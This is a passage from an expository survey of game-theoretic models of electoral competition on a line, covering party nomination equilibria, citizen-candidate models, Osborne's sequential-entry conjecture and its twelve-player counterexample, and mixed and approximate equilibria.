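Under plurality, two candidates always have an equilibrium if a fixed order settles ties, but three may not. In one of the paper's examples, one voter is at 1, one is at 2 and two are at 4. Candidates $a$ and $c$ can stand anywhere from 1 to 2, and $b$ anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5. Ties go to $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$, and $c$ prefers a win by $b$ to a win by $a$.

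Candidate $b$ always gets the two voters at 4. If $a$ and $c$ stand apart, they get one vote each and $b$ wins. So $a$ moves to $c$'s position, takes both voters there and wins the tie with $b$. Then $c$ moves away again to let $b$ win. The cycle depends on $c$ being willing to act as a spoiler. (If candidates may withdraw, there is an equilibrium in which $b$ stays out and the other two stand at 2.)

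With four candidates, there may be no equilibrium when ties are broken at random, even if every candidate is purely selfish. The paper's example has one voter at each whole number from 1 to 6. Two candidates can stand anywhere from 1.5 to 3.25, and the other two anywhere from 3.75 to 5.5.

### Four parties chasing first place

In *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections*, parties again choose nominees from lists, and the voting rule is plurality. A party's payoff is 1 if its nominee comes first, alone or tied, and 0 otherwise. A party therefore switches nominees only if it is losing and the switch would make it a winner.

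Two parties on a line always have an equilibrium under these payoffs, even if their candidate lists have gaps. The party with the candidate nearest the median nominates that candidate. The other party nominates someone who can tie if it has such a candidate, and otherwise it cannot win. The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its two-party counterexample uses voters whose rankings do not fit on a line.

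Four parties can have no equilibrium even if their ranges don't overlap. This version of the paper's example has 22 voters: five at point 2, two at 3, six at 5, two at 9 and seven at 11. The far-left party's only candidate is at 0 and the far-right party's is at 13. The centre-left party can nominate a candidate at 3 or 5, and the centre-right party can nominate one at 6 or 10.

| Centre-left | Centre-right | Votes, from far left to far right | Winner | Who switches |
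|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0, 7, 8, 7 | centre-right | centre-left to 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5, 8, 2, 7 | centre-left | centre-right to 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5, 8, 9, 0 | centre-right | centre-left to 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0, 13, 9, 0 | centre-left | centre-right to 6 |

In the last row, the centre-right party gives up one of its nine votes in order to win, because its move cuts the centre-left party from 13 votes to seven. If the parties wanted votes instead, neither would leave this row, so the desire to win prevents an equilibrium here. In the earlier example, with candidates at 1 and 7 against 2 and 6, the desire for votes prevented one. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the cycle would disappear, because the median is 5 and the centre-left party would win with its candidate there.

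### Voters who agree about parties but not about candidates

The paper's main result is a polynomial-time algorithm for voters who agree on the order of the parties but not on the order of the candidates within them. Each voter has single-peaked preferences along their own line, on which each party's candidates are next to each other. Faliszewski and colleagues call such preferences party-aligned single-peaked.

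Suppose party A has candidates $a_1$ and $a_2$ and party B has only $b$. One voter ranks them $a_2, b, a_1$, another $a_1, b, a_2$, and a third $a_1, a_2, b$. Party A gets two votes with either candidate, but not from the same two voters. Switching from $a_1$ to $a_2$ gains the first voter, who sees $a_2$ as the moderate one, and loses the second, who sees $a_1$ that way.

Even with two parties and three voters, such disagreements can prevent an equilibrium. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$, another ranks them $b_1, a_2, b_2, a_1$, and the third ranks them $a_2, b_2, a_1, b_1$. Party A wins if both parties nominate their first candidate or both nominate their second, and party B wins otherwise. There is no equilibrium because the losing party can always win by switching candidates.

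An efficient algorithm is possible because each voter can only vote for one of two neighbouring parties. Suppose a voter's favourite candidate belongs to party A, and of the two candidates at the ends of A's block, the voter prefers the right-hand one. The left-hand one is then the voter's least favourite in A, and everyone further left is worse still, so the voter prefers whoever A nominates to any nominee from a party on the left. The voter also prefers all candidates of the next party on the right to anyone beyond them, so the vote goes either to A or to that party.

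A party's total therefore depends on its own nominee and those of the two parties next to it. The algorithm tries each possible winning score and works inwards from both ends of the party order to the party that is meant to win, keeping only the latest nominees and their votes. It resembles Bhaskar and Pyne's algorithm for a common list, except that here the order of the parties is known in advance. A computer can also find that order from the rankings. Any candidate whom some voter ranks last must belong to a party at one of the ends, and similar evidence gives the order of the remaining parties.

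However, the paper's check on losing parties needs a correction. It accepts a losing party's nominee if none of the party's other candidates would reach the current winning score. In the last row of the table, that score is 13 and the centre-right party's other candidate would get only eight votes, so the row passes. But switching to that candidate would also lower the winner's score, making eight votes enough to win. The algorithm would therefore report an equilibrium where there is none.

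The result still holds, because a switch changes the totals of at most three parties, the one that switches and its two neighbours. The algorithm can also try every possibility for which four parties have the most votes and how many votes each has. At least one of the four keeps its total after any switch. To win, the switching party must beat the highest of these unchanged totals and its neighbours' new totals. Calculating the neighbours' totals requires the nominees of the two nearest parties on each side of the switching party. The algorithm takes longer but still runs in polynomial time.

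Agreement about a single line of candidates does not help in the same way, because a party's candidates may be scattered along it. The problem is then NP-hard. The proof uses a puzzle in which we are given sets of three elements and must choose some that cover every element exactly once. For example, given the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {1,4,5}, choosing the first two covers each number from 1 to 6 exactly once.

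Each set becomes a stretch of the line with two voters. Each element becomes a party with a candidate in every stretch whose set contains it. These parties never win, so they don't mind where they stand. In the example, one further party can stand in any of the three stretches, and it needs both voters there to win. It wins if the six element parties all stand in the stretches for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, leaving the third free. If the sets were {1,2,3}, {1,4,5} and {2,5,6}, the parties for elements 3, 4 and 6 would each have to stand in a different stretch. The further party could not win in any of them and would return to a separate part of the line, where it and a rival displace each other forever. Larger puzzles need one further party for every set left over.

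### Several districts at once

In a parliamentary election, a party also has to decide which district each candidate should stand in. Harrenstein and Turrini (2022), in *Computing Nash Equilibria for District-based Nominations*, let parties distribute their candidates among districts that each elect one member by plurality. Each party wants as many seats as possible and may put several candidates in one district and none in another.

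Extra candidates can help a party by drawing votes from its rivals. In one of the paper's examples, 18 voters choose between $a_1$, $b$ and $c$, who belong to parties A, B and C. Five voters prefer $a_1$, seven prefer $b$ and six prefer $c$, so $b$ wins. But party A has other potential candidates, including $a_2$, whom three of $b$'s voters prefer to $b$, and $a_3$, whom three of $c$'s voters prefer to $c$. If party A nominates both alongside $a_1$, then $b$ gets four votes, $c$ gets three, and $a_1$ wins with five.

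Combining districts can also create instability, even when each district would be stable alone. Suppose every voter in two districts ranks the candidates in the order $a_1, b, a_2$. Party A wants $a_1$ to face $b$, so that $a_2$ can win the other district unopposed. Party B wants $b$ to face $a_2$. Whatever they choose, one of them gains by moving a candidate to the other district. An equilibrium always exists if there are at least as many districts as candidates, since every candidate can have a district to themselves.

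Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete if there is a fixed limit on the number of candidates per party. Without a limit it is probably harder, because even checking a proposed equilibrium can take a long time. For example, a party with ten candidates and ten districts can place its candidates in about 26 billion ways.

### Parties that care what the winner does

A party may care less about holding office than about what the winner does for its supporters. Lin, Lu and colleagues study such parties in *A Computational Analysis of Strategic Nominations*. In their games, every candidate brings some benefit to each party's supporters, and a candidate who brings more in total is more likely to win. A party's payoff is the expected benefit to its own supporters, including what they would get if a rival won.

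Suppose party B's nominee would bring 1 to A's supporters and 5 to B's. Party A can nominate a loyalist, who would bring 6 to its own supporters and nothing to B's, or a moderate, who would bring 4 to each. Nominees with equal totals have an even chance of winning, and each extra point raises a nominee's chance by five percentage points. The loyalist has a 50% chance of winning and the moderate 60%. But A's supporters can expect 3.5 with the loyalist and only 2.8 with the moderate, so A nominates the loyalist, who is less likely to win.

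In earlier work, Lin and colleagues proved that two such parties always have an equilibrium if every candidate benefits their own party's supporters more than any rival candidate would. The proof covers two formulas for the chances of winning: a linear one, as in this example, and a smooth curved one called softmax. With three or more parties, there may be no equilibrium under softmax, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general. If the candidate with the highest total always wins, an equilibrium always exists, but with $m$ parties, the best possible total benefit to supporters can be up to $m$ times what they get in equilibrium.

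Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition*, let two parties choose policies instead of nominees, and proved that there is always an equilibrium, even with several issues. With a single issue, a policy $z$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and its benefit to a voter is $z$ multiplied by the voter's preference, which can be positive or negative. If A's supporters' preferences add up to $Q_A$ and B's to $Q_B$, neither larger than 1 in size, then A's chance of winning is

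$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8}(z_A - z_B)(Q_A + Q_B).$$

Let $Q_A = -0.4$ and $Q_B = 0.6$, and let B choose 1. If A chooses $-1$, it has a 45% chance of winning, and its supporters' expected benefit is $-0.04$. Moving to 0 raises A's chance to 47.5% but lowers that benefit to $-0.21$. So A stays at $-1$ and B at 1. Under this formula, two parties whose supporters disagree always choose opposite ends of the line. Voters in this model have no favourite point between the ends, and a party that moves to the centre gives up much of what its supporters want for only a slightly better chance of winning.

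## What happens when candidates can also stay out?

In the last example, both parties have to compete, even if they would rather stay out. If people can decline to stand, the number of candidates becomes part of the outcome, and an arrangement is stable only if nobody else wants to stand. Below, a player is anyone who may stand, and a candidate is a player who does.

### Citizens who can only stand as themselves

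In *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates* (Osborne and Slivinski, 1996), each citizen has only one available position, the fewest a candidate can have. A citizen can stand at their own favourite point or stay out, because everyone knows that the winner will carry out their own favourite policy.

All citizens decide simultaneously whether to stand. Standing costs $c$, and holding office is worth $b$. Each citizen's payoff also falls by the distance between their favourite point and the winner's, whether or not they stand. If nobody stands, the outcome is infinitely bad for everyone, so at least one citizen always stands.

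Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, with $c = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, and the candidates are at 0.3 and 0.7. Each wins with probability ½, so each expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) - 0.2 = -0.15.$$

A candidate who withdrew would save the cost but let the other win for certain, for a payoff of $-0.4$. Both therefore stay in.

No other citizen wants to run against the candidates at 0.3 and 0.7. A citizen at 0.5 would get 20% of the votes against 40% for each of the others, and would bear the cost of running without changing the result. A citizen at 0.4 would do even worse, because they would take more votes from the candidate at 0.3 than from the one at 0.7, and the candidate further from them would win.

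The two candidates cannot both be at the median, because a third citizen slightly to one side would then win with almost half the votes. They cannot be very far apart either. If they were at 0.1 and 0.9, a citizen at 0.5 would win with 40%. With these costs and benefits, every equilibrium has exactly two candidates, at equal distances of less than ⅓ from the median. The model therefore predicts two-candidate elections, as Downs did, but with the candidates always taking different positions.

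If office is worth less, a candidate may prefer to avoid the cost of standing and let a similar rival win. With $b = 0.2$, the two candidates must each be at least 0.1 from the median for both to stand, and one citizen at the median standing unopposed is also an equilibrium. If office is worth more, more people may stand, though a tie between $k \geq 3$ candidates requires $b$ to be at least $kc$.

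A candidate may even stand knowing that they will lose. Suppose voters are distributed unevenly, so that the left candidate would beat the right one in a two-way race. A middle candidate who prefers the right one can take enough votes from the left that the other two tie. Osborne and Slivinski suggest that Ross Perot reasoned this way in the 1992 American presidential election, since he seemed to campaign harder when George Bush's chances looked better.

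The outcome also depends on the voting rule. If the top two candidates go to a second round whenever nobody has a majority, two candidates can share the median in the example above. A newcomer beside them could reach the second round but would lose it. Osborne and Slivinski found that plurality allows a two-candidate equilibrium for all the costs and benefits that allow one under this system, and for some others. This is a version of Duverger's law, the claim that plurality elections favour two parties.

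Besley and Coate (1995) independently developed the citizen-candidate idea in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1997. Their model has a finite number of citizens who vote strategically, so they may desert a favourite who cannot win. It always has an equilibrium, though sometimes only in mixed strategies, and it can handle several issues at once. In one example with two issues, there are equilibria with two candidates even though every policy loses to some other in a head-to-head vote. No newcomer can adopt the policy that would beat both candidates unless they favour it themselves, because citizens can offer only the policies they favour.

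Besley and Coate mainly wanted to know whether elections choose policies well. If governing takes no special skill and is no personal burden, the outcome is always efficient, meaning that no other policy would benefit someone without hurting anyone else. Efficiency is a weak test, since replacing the winner's favourite policy would normally hurt at least the winner. If some citizens govern better than others, voters may elect a less capable one.

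### Free positions, chosen at the same time

In this version, players can enter at any position or stay out, and they care only about the result. They prefer winning to tying with one other candidate, such a tie to staying out, and staying out to losing. If they all decide simultaneously, there is no pure equilibrium with three players for any distribution of voters, and none with four or more for almost any distribution (Osborne 1993, Proposition 3).

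The proof goes through the possible numbers of candidates:

- With no candidates, any player could stand and win.
- With one, another player could copy that candidate's position and tie.
- With two, both must be at the median, and a third player could stand beside them and win.
- With three or more, all must tie, because a loser would have stayed out. There must also be a pair at each end, as in the game where everyone must stand, so three candidates are too few, and with four or more the last pair balances only by coincidence.

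Evenly spread voters are one such coincidence, so four players paired at ¼ and ¾ are still in equilibrium if they prefer a four-way tie to staying out.

An equilibrium also exists if standing costs more than a two-way tie is worth. One candidate stands at the median, and the others stay out because they could at best tie.

### Candidates who can wait

When everyone decides at once, a player who considers moving assumes that the set of rivals will stay the same. Osborne thought this unreasonable, because the player's new position may tempt someone else to enter. He therefore studied a second game, in which each player may enter in any period or keep waiting. Nobody can move or withdraw after entering, and the election takes place once no more players want to enter.

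Since players can now react to one another, we need a stronger kind of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. A player therefore cannot deter a rival by threatening to do something that would hurt the player too. (Osborne used a slightly weaker version that ignores points the game could reach only if several players departed from their strategies in the same period.)

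With three players, exactly one enters. Suppose voters are evenly spread and the first player enters at ½, the median, in the first period. If a second player enters at 0.6, the third can enter at 0.49 and win with 49.5% of the votes, against 45% for the second. If the second player also enters at ½, the third again wins from 0.49, because the other two split the remaining votes. Whoever enters second would lose to the third, so neither of the remaining players enters and the first wins unopposed.

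For some distributions, the lone candidate can also be far from the median, and even more extreme than every voter, if any second candidate would lose to a third. Osborne ruled this out for symmetric distributions with one peak, and suspected that it depends on there being only three players. With four or five players, he found an equilibrium in which all but two enter at the median. As in the three-player case, the two who stay out do so because each fears the other would enter.

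### One turn each

In the mid-1980s, Osborne and Amoz Kats considered a stricter order of play. Each of $n$ players gets one turn, sees what the earlier players did, and either chooses a position or stays out for good. A player who is one of $r$ candidates tied for first place gets $1/r$, one who stays out gets 0, and one who stands and loses gets $-1$. In *A conjecture about the subgame perfect equilibria of a model of sequential location*, Osborne (2025) states the conjecture that this game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium outcome, in which the first and last players enter at the median and everybody else stays out.

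With two players, the first must choose the median, because otherwise the second could take a position closer to it and win. The second then does best to choose the median too.

Suppose there are three players, voters are evenly spread, and player 1 chooses ½. We have just seen that a second candidate would lose to a third, so player 2 stays out. Player 3 then joins player 1 at ½, and each gets half the votes. Player 1 could not do better elsewhere. For example, if player 1 chose 0.3, player 2 could choose 0.6 and get 55% of the votes. Player 3 could then get at most just under 40%, by standing slightly to the right of player 2, but player 1 would still have 45%. So player 3 would stay out and player 2 would win. *Arguments related to a conjecture about the subgame perfect equilibria* gives a suitable reply to every other opening move. The best that player 1 can do away from the median is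 a three-way tie, by standing at the end of the line.

With four players, player 2 has to consider both later players. If player 1 is at ½ and player 2 enters at 0.3, player 3 can enter at 0.6. Players 1, 2 and 3 then have 15%, 40% and 45% of the vote. Player 4 could get almost 40% by entering just to the right of player 3, but would still be behind player 2, so player 4 stays out and player 3 wins.

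Osborne reports that exhaustive analysis proves the conjecture for up to four players. The natural next step is to extend the result to more players by induction. If player 2 stays out, the rest of the game is the same as with one player fewer. But the proof must also show that player 2 would lose by entering anywhere on the line, which depends on everything the later players might do.

### A plan for twelve players

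De Vries (2015), in *Duverger's (f)law*, a master's thesis, proposed a way for player 2 to enter profitably. The plan requires twelve players, of whom seven stand. In order of position, they are:

| Position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Vote share | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Six candidates tie and get ⅙ each, while player 1, at the median, loses. The last five players stay out because a newcomer could get at most 10%.

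The order of entry matters. Suppose all seven candidates are in place and the one at 0.6 could shift to 0.61. That candidate would still get 15%, since the neighbours at 0.5 and 0.8 have not moved. But the candidate at 0.8 would drop to 14.5%, leaving five winners instead of six. Whoever enters last must therefore stand between two other winners, where any such shift would push one of them ahead. Players 6 and 7 take 0.2 and 0.8, which meet this condition.

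The five players who stay out also matter. Player 3 might deviate from the plan by entering at 0.75, where it would get more votes than anyone else if no one entered afterwards. De Vries showed that the nine remaining players could all enter in reply, so that ten candidates, including player 3, tie with 9.375% each. Player 3 would then get only ⅒. But de Vries also had to show that every player would want to take part in such a reply, and Osborne judged the argument incomplete. De Vries and Osborne, working with Jurjen Kamphorst and Jeffrey Rosenthal, could neither confirm nor refute it.

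*Stochastic Simulation of Sequential Game-Theory Voting Models* (Rosenthal, 2016) uses a computer search instead. The program changes one player's choice at random, lets the later players look for their best replies, and keeps the change if it helps. With 50 tries per player, a seven-player game would require checking about 780 billion combinations, so Rosenthal reduced the number of tries. After several days, the seven-player search settled on the conjectured outcome, as the searches with five and six players had.

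This is weaker support than it seems, because random numbers almost never produce an exact tie. Rosenthal had to give the program a fixed chance of choosing the median or copying another player, since otherwise it could not find even the two-player equilibrium. That did not help it find other exact points. When Rosenthal put the first five players at the positions in de Vries's plan, the program kept players 6 and 7 out, although positions 0.2 and 0.8 would have given each of them ⅙.

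Rosenthal also tried payoffs that rise smoothly with vote share, and the program then found positions very close to 0.2 and 0.8. But smooth payoffs change the game, and with three players the search found an outcome in which players 2 and 3 enter at the median and player 1 stays out.

The simulations showed why de Vries needed so many players. In a seven-player game where the first two players entered at 0.5 and 0.1, player 3 sometimes entered between 0.7 and 0.8 and won outright. Rosenthal first thought this was an error, then found it was the right move. Only four players remained after player 3, too few to make the reply de Vries described.

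### A theorem without ties

Osborne (2024), in *Sequential entry into electoral competition when the possibility of ties is limited*, proved a version of the conjecture for any number of players, assuming that candidates can tie for first place only if they share a position. Players may choose from a restricted list, as long as it has a position fairly close to the median on each side. For voters evenly spread from 0 to 1, the list needs one position between ⅙ and ½ and another between ½ and ⅚. The first and last players then enter at the listed position nearest the median, and nobody else enters.

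The proof is short because the assumption about ties forces all the candidates together. Everyone who stands must have a chance of winning, and without ties between positions, only one position can win. The last player must be among the candidates, since joining the others always brings a chance of victory. The remaining steps are:

1. The shared position is the one nearest the median, because otherwise the last player could move there and win a majority.
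2. There are at least two candidates. If the last player were going to stand alone, the player before could enter at the position nearest the median, and the last player could then do no better than join.
3. There are at most two. If three or more shared the position, the last player could move to a listed position on the other side of the median and get more than a third of the votes, while each of the others got less.
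4. The other candidate is player 1. Suppose player 1 enters at the position nearest the median. Any later candidates must all share one position, and they would lose if it were a different one. So they join player 1, who has a share in the win and is better off than by staying out.

Suppose there are seven players and the list contains only 0.25, 0.45 and 0.8. With evenly spread voters, a tie for first place between different positions would require at least eight candidates, so the theorem applies, and players 1 and 7 enter at 0.45. If player 2 entered at 0.8 instead of staying out, player 1 would lead by 62.5% to 37.5%. Player 2 would win if a third candidate entered at 0.25 or 0.45, but the third candidate would lose, so nobody would enter there.

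The theorem also covers unrestricted positions if someone with strict preferences between positions breaks ties. But if the earliest entrant wins any tie, only player 1 stands. Rosenthal and Phil Morenz showed this by working backwards from the last player, who never enters a losing position. The player before cannot rely on the last player's entry to turn a losing position into a winning one, because the last player enters only to win outright. The same reasoning applies back to player 2, who can at best tie with a candidate at the median and would lose that tie.

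### The counterexample

*Sequential Candidate Entry* (Dagaev, 2026) refuted the original conjecture on 29 November 2026. With twelve players and evenly spread voters, the game has a subgame perfect equilibrium whose outcome differs from the conjectured one. Dagaev developed the arguments with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and also published a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

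The proof keeps de Vries's first two moves, 0.5 and 0.1, but the next five players don't have to follow the plan. Player 2 only has to get at least ⅒ in some equilibrium of the rest of the game. Player 2 then prefers entering to staying out if player 1 opens at 0.5. If player 1 does anything else, the outcome already differs from the conjecture.

Player 2's fate depends mostly on player 3. For each move player 3 could make, Dagaev selects an equilibrium of the remaining game so that two conditions hold:

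- If player 3 enters at 0.9, players 2 and 3 both win and get at least ⅒ each.
- If any other move gives player 3 more than ⅒, player 2 is also a winner.

All winners get the same payoff, so whichever move is best for player 3 gives player 2 at least ⅒.

For the first condition, suppose the next two players enter at 0.3 and 0.7. The five candidates, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, now have a fifth of the votes each. A newcomer can get at most a tenth. Nobody enters to lose, so if anyone else enters, the highest vote share must fall to a tenth or less. Pushing it below a tenth would take two newcomers in each of the four gaps, or eight in all, but only seven players are left. So the highest share must be exactly a tenth, which requires exactly one newcomer at each of the five occupied positions. The original five therefore win whether or not anybody joins them, and get either ⅕ or ⅒. Dagaev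 then works backwards to show that players 2 and 3 get at least ⅒ in every equilibrium that follows 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9.

The second condition takes up most of the paper. The outcomes to avoid are those where player 3 gets more than ⅒ and player 2 loses. These outcomes have at most nine winners, and since all winners must have equal vote shares, Dagaev can show that one, four or five players enter after the first two. In many of these cases, some player could gain by shifting slightly towards another winner, like the candidate at 0.6 in de Vries's plan. The hard part is showing that later players cannot undo the gain.

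In other cases, Dagaev shows only that at least one equilibrium avoids the bad outcome. For example, player 3 might enter between 0.7 and 0.8 and hope that nobody follows, as in Rosenthal's simulations. With nine players still to come, somebody does follow in at least one equilibrium, and the proof uses that equilibrium.

There can be several equilibria because players are sometimes indifferent between their best moves. Dewatripont (1987), in *The Role of Indifference in Sequential Models of Spatial Competition*, found the same effect with three shops that open in turn. If the first two are at ¼ and ¾, the third gets a quarter of the customers anywhere between them. At 0.3 it leaves the first shop with 27.5% and the second with 47.5%, and at 0.7 these shares are reversed. The first two shops' choices therefore depend on where they expect the third to locate when it is indifferent.

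Dagaev's construction is compatible with Osborne's theorem because it relies on exact ties between candidates at different positions, which the theorem excludes. A slight change in the distribution of voters could break the ties and turn winners into losers. Dagaev notes that the candidates' positions would then have to change too, and that every step would need checking again.

The proof does not identify all the moves in the new equilibrium. It does not even show that the first two are 0.5 and 0.1, since player 1 may prefer to open elsewhere. It also does not settle whether the conjectured outcome is a second equilibrium of the same game, or whether a counterexample exists with fewer than twelve players.

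Dagaev says the arguments would need to be revisited for more than twelve players, but de Vries's remark that extra players can stay out before the plan begins appears to be enough to extend the result. With thirteen players, suppose player 1 takes ½ and player 2 stays out. The other eleven are then in the same situation as the eleven who follow an opening at ½ in the twelve-player game, so there is an equilibrium in which player 3 enters. If player 1 opens differently or player 2 enters, the conjecture fails anyway. The same step works for any larger number, which leaves five to eleven players as the cases where the conjecture might still be true.

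## What can be predicted when no pure equilibrium exists?

Three vote-maximizers who can choose any position on a line have no pure equilibrium, and neither do two parties with nominees at {1, 7} and {2, 6}. We may still be able to predict how often they will choose each position, or how much any of them could gain by moving.

### Choosing at random

If every agent has a finite list of positions, there is always a mixed equilibrium. John Nash proved this in 1951 for every game with finitely many players and choices. For any probabilities the agents might use, the gain from a choice is the number of votes it would bring above the agent's current average, or zero if it would bring fewer. Adding each gain to the probability of its choice, then rescaling so that each agent's probabilities add up to 1, gives new probabilities that depend continuously on the old ones. By a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer,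 at least one set of probabilities therefore stays the same. That set is an equilibrium, because if some choice still beat an agent's average, rescaling would lower the probability of a choice the agent already uses that does no better than average, and the set would have changed.

In the example with {1, 7} and {2, 6}, party 1 gets two votes if the nominees are on the same side of the median and four if they are on opposite sides. Suppose party 2 nominates its candidate at 2 with probability $q$. Party 1 then expects $4-2q$ votes if it nominates its candidate at 1 and $2+2q$ if it nominates the one at 7. If these differ, party 1 nominates the better candidate for certain and party 2 has a single best response, which restarts the cycle. They are equal only at $q = ½$. The same reasoning applies to party 2, so each party nominates either candidate with probability ½. Party 1 expects three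 votes and party 2 expects six. All four pairs of nominees are equally likely, but party 2 wins in each case.

With two parties and no costs, one party's gain is the other's loss, and this makes an equilibrium easy to compute. Party 1 can look for the probabilities that guarantee it the most votes on average, whomever party 2 nominates. If it nominates its candidate at 1 with probability $p$ and guarantees itself $w$ votes, the problem is to make $w$ as large as possible subject to

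$$2p + 4(1-p) \geq w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4p + 2(1-p) \geq w.$$

This is a linear program, and its solution is $p = ½$ and $w = 3$. Party 2 solves a similar problem and can guarantee itself six votes. The two guarantees add up to all nine votes, so neither party can get more than its guarantee while the other sticks to its probabilities. The duality theorem of linear programming ensures that the guarantees always add up to the total number of votes. The method also works with costs, because the imaginary payments between the two parties restore the fixed total.

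With three parties, the inequalities are no longer linear, because they multiply one rival's probabilities by another's. Fixing the total payoff doesn't make an equilibrium much easier to find. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-player games in general, and any such game becomes a three-player game of this kind if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff keeps the total fixed. Whether elections on a line are easier, with or without costs, seems to be unknown.

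### Three agents on a free line

Nash's theorem doesn't cover agents who can stand anywhere, because they have infinitely many choices. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin later proved an existence theorem that does. Two agents still choose only medians when they can choose at random. For three agents and evenly spread voters, *Existence and Computation of Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for 3-Firms Location Problem* (Shaked, 1982) gives an equilibrium in which each agent picks a point uniformly at random between ¼ and ¾ of the way along the line.

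Rasmusen (2001), in notes on the article, calls the algebra behind it "unusually difficult", but the answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose one agent stands at $z$, a distance $a$ from the left end of the middle half and $b$ from the right end, so that $a+b = ½$, and its two rivals choose their positions at random.

| Where the rivals are | Probability | Agent's expected vote share |
|---|---|---|
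| Both to the right | $4b^2$ | $z + b/6$ |
| Both to the left | $4a^2$ | $1 - z + a/6$ |
| One on each side | $8ab$ | $1/8$ |

The agent's expected share is $\tfrac{4}{3}(a+b)^2$, which is ⅓ wherever the agent stands in the middle half. Outside the middle half, the expected share is lower, falling to about 21% at either end of the line. No position has an expected share above ⅓, so no agent can gain by changing its probabilities.

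The centre is a risky position here. An agent at ½ gets 54% of the votes if both rivals are on the same side and only 12.5% on average if they are on opposite sides. Each case has probability ½, so the agent expects about a third of the votes. An agent at ¼ expects the same share with much less risk, because both rivals are always to its right.

Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, found another equilibrium of the same game. One agent always stands at ½ and the other two choose at random between 5/24 and 19/24. For $t$ between 5/24 and ½, each of them stands to the left of $t$ with probability

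$$F(t) = 1 - (24t-4)^{-1/3},$$

and the right half is the mirror image. They favour the outer parts of the range, and about 64% of the time each is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The agent at the centre expects 39.6% of the votes and the others 30.2% each. Any of the three could be the one at the centre, and nothing in the model picks it out. Osborne and Pitchik showed that this is the only kind of equilibrium in which at least one agent makes a definite choice, but they did not rule out others in which all three randomize in different ways.

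### Many agents

Another reason Osborne and Pitchik studied mixed equilibria is that pure ones can be very fragile. Five agents have a pure equilibrium if voters are evenly spread, but none if the density of voters curves even slightly upwards or downwards along the whole line. A mixed equilibrium in which all agents use the same probabilities exists for any continuous distribution of voters and three or more agents, but it seems impossible to write down a formula for it except in Shaked's case.

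As the number of agents grows, their equilibrium distribution approaches that of the voters. Suppose $n$ agents choose positions with density $f$, and the voters have density $c$. When $n$ is large, an agent at $z$ almost certainly has close neighbours on both sides. On average it wins a stretch of length $1/(nf(z))$, which contains a fraction $c(z)/(nf(z))$ of the voters. In equilibrium this fraction must equal $1/n$ at every position the agents use, so $f(z) = c(z)$. The proof assumes that the voters' distribution is smooth and that the equilibria approach some smooth limit.

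Frongillo and colleagues removed the need for smoothness when there are only finitely many favourite positions. They proved that with enough agents (always more than 43, and more still if some position has few supporters), each position's probability is within $1/n$ of its share of the voters. This is because every agent must expect $1/n$ of the votes, but anyone who goes to a position gets more than $1/n$ if agents choose it much less often than its voters justify, and less if they choose it too often.

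The same theorem applies to forecasting contests in which the most accurate forecast wins. If many forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 70%, one who reports this belief honestly almost never wins, because someone else's forecast is closer whether it rains or not. In equilibrium, about 70% of them forecast a 100% chance of rain and the rest forecast a 0% chance.

As Babel and colleagues point out, these results require each voter to have one best position and the number of these positions to be finite. When voters are spread continuously along a line and agents can choose any point on it, each voter's best position is their own point. There are then infinitely many best positions, so the theorem does not apply.

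### Do parties choose by lot?

A party that chose its nominee at random would have to justify this to its members. It would also have no particular reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. In the example, party 1 expects three votes with either candidate, so it loses nothing by always nominating the same one. It needs to choose them with equal probability only so that party 2 can't exploit its choice.

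Osborne and Pitchik offer another interpretation, based on John Harsanyi's 1973 work, in which nobody randomizes on purpose. Each agent makes a definite choice based on something its rivals do not know, such as the results of a private survey. Suppose each party in the example slightly prefers one of its two candidates, for reasons its rival cannot see, and is equally likely to prefer either. Party 1 then expects party 2 to nominate each candidate with probability ½. Either of party 1's own candidates would get three votes on average, so it nominates the one it prefers. The same reasoning applies to party 2, so each party's choice looks random to the other. This interpretation works well when agents choose from short lists of positions. The existing theorems do not strictly apply when agents can choose any point on the line, although Osborne and Pitchik thought it possible to extend them.

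Timing is a harder problem, because whichever nominees the two parties end up with, one party wishes it had chosen differently. Osborne and Pitchik therefore think random choice makes most sense when a decision is more or less irreversible, like the site of a shop. Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra (2024), in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, go further and call mixed equilibria "an artifact of static games". In their model, two candidates of different strength each decide when to announce a policy, and both prefer to go second. They never announce simultaneously if that would mean randomizing. Often there is a single equilibrium, in which the stronger candidate goes first. In the example with {1, 7} and {2, 6}, anyone who knows which party nominates first can predict both parties' votes exactly, while the mixed equilibrium gives only averages.

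Even taken at face value, a mixed equilibrium is of little use for predicting any single election. Osborne and Pitchik predict that, across many separate three-candidate races, either positions will be evenly distributed over the middle half of the spectrum, or one candidate will always be in the centre with the other two usually near the quarter points.

### Positions that are almost stable

We can also keep definite choices and ask how far they must be from equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all votes by moving alone. Bhaskar and Pyne (2024), in *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line*, worked out how small $\varepsilon$ can be. They let agents stand arbitrarily close together but, at first, not on the same spot.

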